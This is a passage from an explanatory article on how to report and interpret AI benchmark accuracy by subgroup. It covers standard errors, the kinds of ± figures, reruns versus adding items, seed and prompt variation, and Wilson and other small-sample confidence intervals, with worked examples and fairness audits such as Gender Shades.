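# Reporting model accuracy by subgroup: standard deviations, significance tests and small samples

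## What does a table of accuracy by subgroup show?

Accuracy is the share of test questions that an AI model answers correctly. Researchers usually measure it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or cases with known right answers. Many papers also report separate scores for parts of the benchmark, divided by school subject, language, type of task, or the group of people the test cases come from. Each part is a subgroup, each question or case is an item, and the table or chart of separate scores is a breakdown. Fairness researchers call this practice "disaggregated evaluation", a term that Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, credit to Barocas and colleagues.

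Authors report accuracy by subgroup because an overall score weights each subgroup by its number of items, so a model can fail badly on a small subgroup and still score high overall.

The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. The products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, were tested on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates differed widely by sex and skin tone. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% with Microsoft's product, 34.5% with Face++ and 34.7% with IBM's. These women made up 21.3% of the portraits but more than 60% of each product's mistakes.

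Publishing the original audit seems to have led companies to improve their products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the products on sale in August 2018. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

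Recent breakdowns are often much larger. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, tested the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 253,674 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's national examinations, and it answered 82.2% correctly. Across the 148 subjects, it scored 97–98% in clinical medicine but only 43–50% in a cluster of legal subjects that includes tax law and civil procedure, so the overall figure would mislead a law firm choosing a model. Overall accuracy also depends on how many questions come from each subject. When Huang and colleagues gave the subjects nearly equal weight, the same answers produced 80.1%, because the large medical subjects, where the model does well, counted for less.

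### Subgroups of items and subgroups of people

The Taiwanese subjects and the *Gender Shades* groups look alike in a table, but a gap means something different in each.

Subgroups defined by subject, task or language contain different items. A model may score lower in law than in medicine because it knows less law, because the law questions are harder, or because of something that has little to do with law. The last explanation may apply to a result from Huang and colleagues, whose scoring software could read an answer in only 64–75% of the model's responses in legal subjects. The model often reached its text limit before settling on one reading of a statute, and each such response counted as wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), electronics had the lowest scores, 57.9% for Grok 4 and 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but every electronics question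 came with a figure. In data structures and algorithm design, where 3 of 39 questions had one, every model scored at least 80%, so the weakness may lie in reading diagrams. The paper sensibly gives the number of questions beside each subject and presents the subject scores as descriptive only.

Giving every subgroup the same items removes part of this problem. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense in more than a hundred languages, using two sets of questions. One is a set of 103 questions that native speakers checked in translation across 131 language varieties. The other has 100 questions per language, which speakers wrote from scratch about local life. Only the translated set allows a fairly direct comparison between languages. The researchers warn that the difficulty of the locally written questions varies substantially from language to language. Even the translated questions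 don't match perfectly, and the team had to drop one about sugar because at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve".

When subgroups are defined by age, sex, dialect or skin tone, the task is the same but the data come from different people. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accuracy gap between such groups is unreliable evidence that the model treats one of them worse, because the mix of cases usually differs between groups too. Readers tend to take the gap as proof anyway. Suppose a hospital model predicts which patients will return within a month, and is right for 95% of clear-cut patients and 60% of borderline ones, whatever group they belong to. If 90% of one group's patients are clear-cut and only half of another's are, the model scores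 91.5% on the first group and 77.5% on the second, a 14-point gap, even though it is equally accurate on similar patients from both groups.

The gap is still harmful, since patients in the second group receive more wrong predictions, but the likely remedy is different. Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking whether a gap remains when similar cases are compared. Buolamwini and Gebru ran a similar check. The African portraits in their collection varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, so they repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits alone, where image quality was consistent and skin tone varied widely. All three products again did worst on darker-skinned women.

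Combining attributes, as *Gender Shades* did with sex and skin tone, can reveal failures that don't appear when results are split by either attribute alone. It also shrinks the subgroups quickly. Herlihy and colleagues describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that contains 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80.

### A score is an estimate

A score of 45% in tax law describes how the model did on the tax law questions in the test, but most readers want to know how it would do on tax law questions in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this generalization explicit by supposing that the questions in a test are a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score is then "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity", in the words of *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for such analyses.

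*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two quantities separate names. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all potential items similar to them. A subgroup's true accuracy is the model's generalized accuracy on that subgroup, meaning the accuracy it would show on an unlimited supply of items like those in the subgroup.

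The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy decides how uncertain a score is. One run measures benchmark accuracy exactly if the model always gives the same answers, and repeated runs will give a precise estimate if its answers vary. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. The Taiwanese benchmark, for example, draws on fifteen years of national examinations, so its law scores need little qualification for someone interested in those past papers, but they are estimates for someone preparing for next year's paper. In *New Report*, its announcement of the publication, NIST leaves the choice to evaluators and urges them to define the accuracy they report.

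A subgroup's accuracy is a good guide to how the model would do on other questions only if those questions are similar. Benchmark builders rarely draw questions at random; they write them or collect what they can find. Statistical methods can account for random variation in which questions were chosen, but if a subgroup's law questions are unusually easy, its accuracy will be a misleading guide to other law questions, however many it contains.

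Four statistical terms come up when authors try to account for that luck. In a made-up language test, a model correctly answers 80 of 100 grammar questions and 70 of a separate set of 100 vocabulary questions.

The standard error says how much an estimate would typically vary if the examiners drew the test again. For questions that are simply right or wrong, Miller gives it as

√( accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items ).

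The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, for grammar accuracy and about 4.6 points for vocabulary accuracy. Testing on more items would make both smaller.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so for grammar it runs from about 72% to 88%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy, though any single interval either contains it or does not.

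A significance test of the 10-point gap between grammar and vocabulary starts by supposing that the two true accuracies are equal. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would then produce a gap of 10 points or more in either direction. The standard error of the gap combines those of the two scores, √(4.0² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.1 points, so the observed gap is about 1.6 standard errors wide and the p-value is about 0.10. By convention, researchers call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this gap is not statistically significant.

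The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the data fit a true gap of zero and one of 20 points about equally well. They don't show that the model is equally good at both. The p-value of 0.10 also doesn't mean that there is a 10% chance of no true difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading first among 25 common misinterpretations and explains that the calculation assumes equality, so it cannot also give the probability of equality. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

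### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

Authors draw four sorts of claim from a breakdown, often within one paragraph. The claims differ in how much evidence they need.

A claim about accuracy in one subgroup, such as "the model gets 45% in tax law", takes the least information to assess. The reader needs the number of items in the subgroup and the width of the confidence interval, and can ignore every other row of the table.

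A claim about a gap between two subgroups needs the uncertainty of the difference. When the subgroups contain separate items, this is larger than the uncertainty of either score, as the language test shows. The claim also needs some reason to think the two sets of items, or the two mixes of people, are comparable, because even a highly significant gap can be due entirely to one subgroup having harder questions.

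A claim about the overall spread, such as Huang and colleagues' report that "accuracy varies by 54 points across subjects", involves every score in the table and the error in each. Some spread would appear even if the model were equally good at everything, so the author has to show that the observed spread is larger than chance would produce with subgroups of those sizes.

Naming the worst subgroup is the most demanding of the four, because its accuracy has to be reliably below that of every other subgroup, including the next lowest. In *Global PIQA*, the best of the models tested reached only 33% on the translated questions in Ekpeye and 37% in Idoma, both languages of Nigeria, while some models averaged over 90% across languages. Performance is clearly very poor in both languages, but it is uncertain whether Ekpeye is the worse of the two, because the scores differ by four points and each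 comes from about a hundred questions, with a standard error of nearly five points.

Buolamwini and Gebru made all four claims, and their evidence for the last is better than most. Three products from different companies were all least accurate on the same subgroup, and the same happened on the South African portraits. Bad luck would be unlikely to put the same subgroup last every time.

### An invented example

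The following breakdown is invented, and its numbers serve for every later calculation. A model answers 1,000 questions in eight subjects.

| Subject | Correct / items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 168 / 200 | 84.0% |
| History | 162 / 200 | 81.0% |
| Law | 144 / 200 | 72.0% |
| Physics | 123 / 150 | 82.0% |
| Medicine | 81 / 100 | 81.0% |
| Economics | 66 / 80 | 82.5% |
| Astronomy | 35 / 40 | 87.5% |
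| Virology | 19 / 30 | 63.3% |
| Total | 798 / 1,000 | 79.8% |

The total reveals very little about the small subjects. Had the model missed every virology question, it would still have scored 77.9% overall.

The table shows that the model scores 72% in law, that it scores 12 points higher in biology than in law, that its accuracy ranges over 24 points, and that its lowest score is in virology. All four statements are true of these 1,000 answers, but some are much better supported than others as claims about the model's true accuracy. The model scores between 81% and 84% in five of the eight subjects, and most of the apparent unevenness comes from the other three. Its highest score, 87.5% in astronomy, and its lowest, 63.3% in virology, are in the two smallest subjects, which together have 70 of the 1,000 questions. Is the model really best at astronomy and worst at virology, or would subjects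 that small tend to end up at the top and bottom of the table anyway?

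## What does a standard deviation beside an accuracy score mean?

Many papers print a second number after each score, as in "80 ± 3". This number can be any of at least five different quantities, and papers often don't say which, but readers take it as a measure of how far to trust the score. For the invented model, which answered 79.8% of 1,000 questions correctly, the second number could be 40, 1.3 or, if the model gives the same answers every time, 0.

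| Number after ± | Computed from | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of item scores | The score on each item | How much scores differ from item to item |
| Standard error | The item scores and the number of items | How far the score would typically move with a new draw of similar items |
| Standard deviation over repeated runs | Several scores of one model on the same items | How much the score changes when the model answers again |
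| Standard deviation over training seeds | Scores of several models trained by the same method | How much the result depends on chance in training |
| Standard deviation over prompt wordings | Scores of one model on the same items, phrased differently | How much the score depends on phrasing |

Some authors instead print half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. Others print the standard deviation of the subgroup scores. Small subgroups inflate this number, as a later section explains.

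A reader who knows the number of questions in a test can sometimes work out what an unlabelled figure is. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of questions scored right or wrong is 40 points, so the 3 in "80 ± 3" cannot be that. It could be a standard error if the test had about 180 questions, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval if it had about 680. If the test had 1,000 questions, the 3 is probably neither, and may instead describe variation over runs, seeds or prompts.

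### Right-or-wrong items

The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the values from the mean.

In law, the invented model got 144 questions right and 56 wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.72, so each right answer lies 0.28 above the average and each wrong answer 0.72 below it. The variance is

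(144 × 0.28² + 56 × 0.72²) / 200 = 0.2016,

and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.45.

The same steps work for any accuracy p. A share p of the items lies 1 − p above the average and a share 1 − p lies p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p),

and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Only the accuracy enters the formula. An author who prints "72% ± 45" has in effect printed the accuracy twice.

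The standard deviation can also mislead readers about how reliable a score is. Virology's standard deviation, 0.48, is close to law's, 0.45, but virology's score is less reliable because it comes from 30 items rather than 200. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of the number of items gives standard errors of 0.45/√200 = 3.2 points for law and 0.48/√30 = 8.8 points for virology. (With as few as 30 items, even the standard error needs care, as the next section explains.) Astronomy has the smallest standard deviation of the eight subjects, 0.33, only because its accuracy is the furthest from 50%. Its standard error, 5.2 points, is larger than law's.

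Standard deviations are more useful when items can earn partial marks. Suppose a model writes two sets of 50 essays and averages 6 out of 10 on both. If every essay in the first set gets a 6, the standard deviation is 0. If half the essays in the second set get a 2 and half get a 10, the standard deviation is 4. A school would care about this difference, which the standard deviation shows and the average doesn't.

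The shortcut √(p(1 − p)) gives the wrong standard deviation when individual scores can take values other than 0 and 1. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the shortcut for all its standard errors, including those for F1, a score that gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting intervals tend to be too wide because, for a given average, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is exactly 0 or 1. The shortcut makes no sense for word error rate, the usual measure in speech recognition, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. A bad transcript can contain so many added words that the rate exceeds 100%, which makes p(1 − p) negative.

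### Running the test again

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Many evaluators therefore run a test several times and report the standard deviation of the overall scores.

That figure can be tiny even when the test is very small. Suppose the invented model gives the same answers on every run. It will score 19 out of 30 in virology each time, and after ten runs its makers can report "63.3% ± 0.0". They could also report ± 0.0 with only three virology questions. The zero correctly describes the variation between runs on those questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other virology questions.

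Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a similar example with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The gap is the same on every run, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5, so the gap doesn't show that the second model is better at such questions in general.

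Real models are rarely perfectly repeatable. Evaluators often try to make them so by setting the "temperature" to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero it always picks the most likely next word. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores on reasoning tests still varied between runs at this setting. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites measurements in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points. The spread over runs can be large or close to zero, depending on the model and the machines.

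### Why more runs cannot replace more items

To work out how much rerunning can achieve, suppose each item has its own probability of a right answer. The model always gets some items right, always gets others wrong, and gets the rest right on some runs and wrong on others. The between-item variance is the variance of these probabilities. The within-item variance is the run-to-run variance of the score on a single item, averaged over the items.

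If the model answers each of n items K times, averaging the K answers divides the within-item variance by K. It does nothing to the between-item variance, because a hard question is still hard the fifth time. Averaging over the n items then divides both by n:

variance of the mean = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n.

The standard error of a score as an estimate of true accuracy reflects two sources of variance: which questions were sampled and how the model happened to answer them. For right-or-wrong items and a single run, the two variances per question add up to p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. The ordinary standard error from one run of n questions, √(p(1 − p)/n), with p estimated by the score, therefore already accounts for both.

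Miller works through a case in which the model's probability of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the within-item variance 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always give its likelier answer, so it would get each item either always right or always wrong. The within-item variance would fall to zero and the between-item variance would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total would stay the same but rerunning could no longer reduce it.

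Miller's case is hypothetical, and in practice rerunning may help less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, running each of two prompt versions five times. On average, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems. Because so few problems had mixed results, even unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Reruns would probably help more at temperatures above the study's fairly low 0.3, or on tests with more problems of middling difficulty.

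If the invented model's virology answers varied in the same proportions as the median model's in that study, the standard error would change as follows.

| Virology test | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, one run | 30 | 8.8 points |
| 30 questions, five runs | 150 | 7.9 points |
| 30 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 7.6 points |
| 60 questions, one run | 60 | 6.2 points |
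| 230 questions, one run | 230 | 3.2 points |

When a claim is about accuracy on questions like those tested, adding thirty questions improves precision more than any number of reruns. It takes about 230 questions to measure accuracy in virology as precisely as in law.

Authors can accidentally hide the problem by treating 30 questions run five times as 150 separate questions. In virology, this would give a standard error of 3.9 points, half the correct figure of 7.9 for an estimate of true accuracy. For someone who cares only about these 30 questions, 3.9 is too large. The difficulty of the questions is then fixed, so only the within-item variance counts, and the correct figure is about 2.0 points. Zhou and colleagues found that, on their programming problems, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed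 set. With correct intervals, they could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

Reruns do help when researchers compare two models on the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the between-item variance cancels out of the difference. Wang found that on most tests the remaining noise comes mainly from answers changing between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, matching the models question by question and averaging over runs reduces the gap needed for statistical significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Scores in law and virology can't be matched this way because they come from different questions.

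### The NIST measurements

The report by Keller and colleagues also centers on the difference between accuracy on a fixed test, which they call benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on similar items, which they call generalized accuracy. They applied this distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a knowledge test in many languages).

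According to NIST, intervals based on the ordinary standard error are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, since the benchmark's questions are fixed. Evaluators can narrow these intervals by running each question more than once. They can narrow them further with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check. Two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

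The statistical model also splits the variance into differences between questions and differences between runs on the same question, and the split was quite different for two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" consists of questions about whether a logical argument is valid. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on both. A model scoring exactly 83% on both would have a standard deviation of item scores of 0.38 on each. But on the penguin task, the models' performance varied less between runs on the same question and more between questions than it did on the logic task. Rerunning would therefore improve precision more on the logic task. The standard deviation of item scores doesn't show this difference because it depends only on the accuracy.

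### Changing the prompt

Adding more items to a test doesn't remove uncertainty about choices that apply to the whole test. If evaluators use one wording of the instructions for every question, any advantage or handicap from that wording affects the entire score. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% interval contains the true value less often as the number of items grows, because the interval gets narrower but leaves out the effect of such choices.

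How much a score varies depends on what changes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences between questions accounted for most of the uncertainty. On a safety benchmark where language models grade the answers, rewording the prompt mattered even less, but the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance.

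*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found much greater sensitivity. Changes to test questions that kept their meaning accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in whether commercial models answered correctly, and for about half in most models with publicly available weights. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Messing only reworded the instructions, whereas *Brittlebench* also added typos, split words and inserted stray punctuation. Averaged over six benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points, and the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points. *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, so its figures include some ordinary variation between runs.

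A setting can also affect one subgroup more than another. In the Taiwanese examinations, for example, a longer text limit would probably raise the law scores most. Authors who vary prompts or settings should therefore report the spread for each subgroup as well as for the total.

### Training the model again

Training a model also involves chance. Developers usually start from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and feed in the training data in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and training again with another seed produces a different model, sometimes a very different one. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.697 ± 0.139 on one dataset for the language model RoBERTa, trained ten times on the same data with different seeds. The 0.139 is the standard deviation across seeds, and a larger test set would not have made it much smaller.

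For subgroups, the main worry is that the gaps can change between training runs while the overall score stays the same. In an early study, *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained each of 27 image-recognition setups 16 times with identical data, settings and seeds, and still got different models because of parallel computation and rounding in the software. In the worst case, one measure of the gap between men and women ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across identical runs. In another case, one run fell below a 20% limit that had figured in a US legal case about discrimination, and an identical run exceeded it. Of the 32 fairness papers they surveyed, from 2016 to 2020, only 34.4% had used more than one training run.

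Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times with different random seeds to predict from US census data whether a person has a high income. The overall score barely changed between runs, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely. Most of that variation disappeared when they kept the order of the training data fixed and changed only the starting weights, so the data order was the main cause. Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the smallest group in the training data. The gap also varied as much between successive passes through the data in one training run as between separate runs, so researchers who can't train a model 50 times can estimate the spread from a single run.

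In the newest study, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a much larger model, the speech recognition model Granite-Speech-2B, six times, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six versions had word error rates within 0.04 points of one another, so a developer would have seen no reason to prefer one. On a test set with speakers from several ethnic groups, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the six versions. The 95% interval for a single version, which accounts only for chance in which recordings were in the test, was 1.76 points wide.

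When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval for the gap between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation over seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. More training data helped more. The researchers also varied how strongly the model compresses audio. With 460 hours of training speech, changing the seed affected the fairness measures more than changing the compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons. That happened in only 6 comparisons with 960 hours of more varied speech. They tested a single family of models, and six seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, as they acknowledge.

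How much the variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A hospital choosing a finished product will use that particular model, so other versions its makers might have trained are irrelevant. But a claim that a new training method narrows the gap between two groups applies to every model the method might produce, so a single model is weak evidence for it, however large the test.

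### When to print a standard deviation

For right-or-wrong items, authors can leave out the standard deviation of item scores and report the number of items and the standard error. For essay marks, word error rates and other graded scores, they should report the standard deviation beside the average, because it shows how much the scores varied.

A standard deviation over runs, seeds or prompt wordings is worth reporting when readers might reasonably ask how much the result depends on that choice. It should never be the only measure of uncertainty for a claim about other, similar questions, because the questions were the same for every run, seed and prompt.

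The label has to state which values the standard deviation describes, how many there were, and what changed between them. Organisers of the NeurIPS conference ask for much the same in their checklist for authors, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). For law, "72.0% (200 questions, one run, standard error 3.2 points)" is enough. If the evaluators had run virology five times, with the variation assumed earlier, they could write "63.3% (30 questions, average of five runs; standard deviation over runs 4.4 points; standard error for similar questions 7.9 points)". Reporting only the 4.4 would make the virology score look almost twice as precise as it is.

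## How precisely is the accuracy of one small subgroup known?

The invented model answered 19 of 30 virology questions correctly, a score of 63.3% with a standard error of 8.8 points. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a score p on n items is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which runs from 46.1% to 80.6% for virology. Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It gives a reasonable answer here, but it can fail badly when the subgroup is smaller or the score is closer to 100%, where strong models increasingly score.

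### Where the textbook interval fails

If the model had answered 37 of the 40 astronomy questions correctly instead of 35, the textbook interval would run from 84.3% to 100.7%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With 30 questions, the upper limit passes 100% for any imperfect score above about 89%.

A perfect score causes a worse problem. If the model gets all 40 questions right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if forty questions had proved that the model never makes a mistake. Both faults occur with real results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found them in the scores of language models on 15 problems from a mathematics competition and on a 20-question test of using software tools. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve. The textbook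 interval relies on it.)

The formula goes wrong because it estimates the uncertainty from the score itself. Near 100%, a score that is too high by chance also gives a standard error that is too small. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 95% will answer ten questions out of ten correctly about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The interval then contains only 100% and misses the true value.

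An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated the ten-question test and measured a coverage of 40%. With 20 questions, coverage was still only 66%.

Many textbooks give a rule for when the formula is safe, such as having at least five right and five wrong answers. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) concluded in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that such rules can't be trusted. Coverage rises and falls as the number of items changes, so adding a few items can make it worse.

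### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. The standard error is calculated from the possible accuracy being considered rather than from the score.

A model might answer all 30 questions in a subgroup correctly. If its true accuracy were 95%, the standard error would be 4.0 points and the score of 100% would be 1.3 standard errors away, so 95% is inside the confidence interval. If its true accuracy were 85%, the standard error would be 6.5 points and the score would be 2.3 standard errors away, so 85% is outside the interval. The interval's lower limit is 88.6%, so a perfect score on 30 questions is compatible with a model that gets one question in nine wrong.

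Solving for the boundaries in general gives

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The middle of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than the score is, as if the test had included about two more right answers and two more wrong ones. For virology, the score is 63.3% and the middle is 61.8%. The limits never go below 0% or above 100%.

| Subject | Correct / items | Score | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
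|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 19 / 30 | 63.3% | 46.1–80.6% | 45.5–78.1% |
| Astronomy | 35 / 40 | 87.5% | 77.3–97.7% | 73.9–94.5% |
| Law | 144 / 200 | 72.0% | 65.8–78.2% | 65.4–77.8% |
| Biology | 168 / 200 | 84.0% | 78.9–89.1% | 78.3–88.4% |

With 200 questions, the two methods agree to within a point. For astronomy, their lower limits differ by more than three points because the subject has few questions and a high score.

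The Wilson interval for virology is so wide that it contains the whole interval for law, and the one for astronomy contains the whole interval for biology. (Deciding whether two subjects really differ takes an interval for the difference, which a later section calculates.)

Small tests of strong models often produce perfect scores. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) examined how Claude, Gemini and GPT responded to one scenario under several conditions, with 30 responses per condition. In many cases, either all 30 responses or none showed the behavior being measured. The paper reports Wilson intervals of 88.6–100% for 30 out of 30 and 0–11.4% for 0 out of 30. The textbook formula would have given both intervals zero width. The paper notes that the Wilson intervals don't show what the models would do in other scenarios.

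### Two alternatives

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit for virology is 43.9%, the true accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 19 or more questions right. Its upper limit is 80.1%, the true accuracy at which the chance of getting 19 or fewer right is 2.5%. For a perfect score on 30 questions, the lower limit is 88.4%, because a model with that true accuracy has a 2.5% chance of getting all 30 right (0.884^30 ≈ 0.025).

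This method guarantees at least 95% coverage if the items are independent. Because the number of right answers is always a whole number, the coverage is usually higher than 95% and the interval wider than necessary.

The Beta interval is Bayesian, meaning it starts from an assumption about the true accuracy and updates it with the data. The usual assumption is that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The updated probabilities then follow a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of right answers plus 1 and the number of wrong answers plus 1. For virology, this is Beta(20, 12), and its middle 95% runs from about 45% to 78%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

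A 95% Beta interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, which readers often wrongly say of confidence intervals. That probability depends on the starting assumption, which can also draw on scores from other subgroups, as a later section discusses.

### How many items it takes

The table gives Wilson intervals for a score of 80%.

| Items | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.0–94.3% | 45 points |
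| 25 | 60.9–91.1% | 30 points |
| 50 | 67.0–88.8% | 22 points |
| 100 | 71.1–86.7% | 16 points |
| 400 | 75.8–83.6% | 8 points |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many items. With ten items, a score of 80% is compatible with a model that gets half of such questions wrong.

Anglin calculated how many items a test needs for a given precision, using the Agresti-Coull interval. This simplified version of Wilson's interval adds two right and two wrong answers, then applies the textbook formula. At 80% accuracy, a test needs 61 items for a margin of 10 points either side and 245 for a margin of 5. None of the eight invented subjects has 245 items. At 95% accuracy, 31 items are enough for the 10-point margin and 93 for the 5-point margin, because scores vary less near 100%.

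Many real subgroups are far smaller. Bowyer and colleagues reported that, as of 2025, FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They also reported that LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, averaged 55 per task. A model that solves one of two problems in a category scores 50%, with a Wilson interval from 9.5% to 90.5%.

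### Simulations with a known answer

Nobody knows a real model's true accuracy, so researchers test intervals on simulated models. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 tests in all. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times.

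At 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of tests, and at smaller sizes it did so less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method, also contained it too rarely. The bootstrap randomly draws items from the test, with repeats, to make a new test of the same size, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. If the model answers every item correctly, every redrawn test also has a perfect score, so the bootstrap, like the textbook formula, gives an interval of zero width.

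The Wilson and Beta intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every test size. The Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the other two. The Beta interval was also too wide on small tests when the true accuracies lay in a narrow range instead of being spread evenly, but this problem shrank quickly with more items.

Later simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) support the same conclusion. They measured the coverage of many kinds of 95% interval on small tests.

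| Items | Textbook | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

These simulations deliberately included difficult cases, such as accuracies close to 0% or 100%. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from the results of real models on large benchmarks, the textbook interval did better. Its coverage was 84.9% at 15 items and 94.9% at 100, so it works nearly as intended for an author with 100 items and a middling score. But the Wilson interval takes no more work, and its coverage never fell below 90.8% in the simulated cases, while the textbook interval's fell to 16.6%. Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a number of items at which the textbook formula becomes safe, because that number depends on the circumstances.

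Wilson's interval can also contain the true accuracy less often than it should. Anglin found a coverage of 89% for 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%, which is still far better than the textbook interval's coverage in similar conditions.

### Questions that belong together

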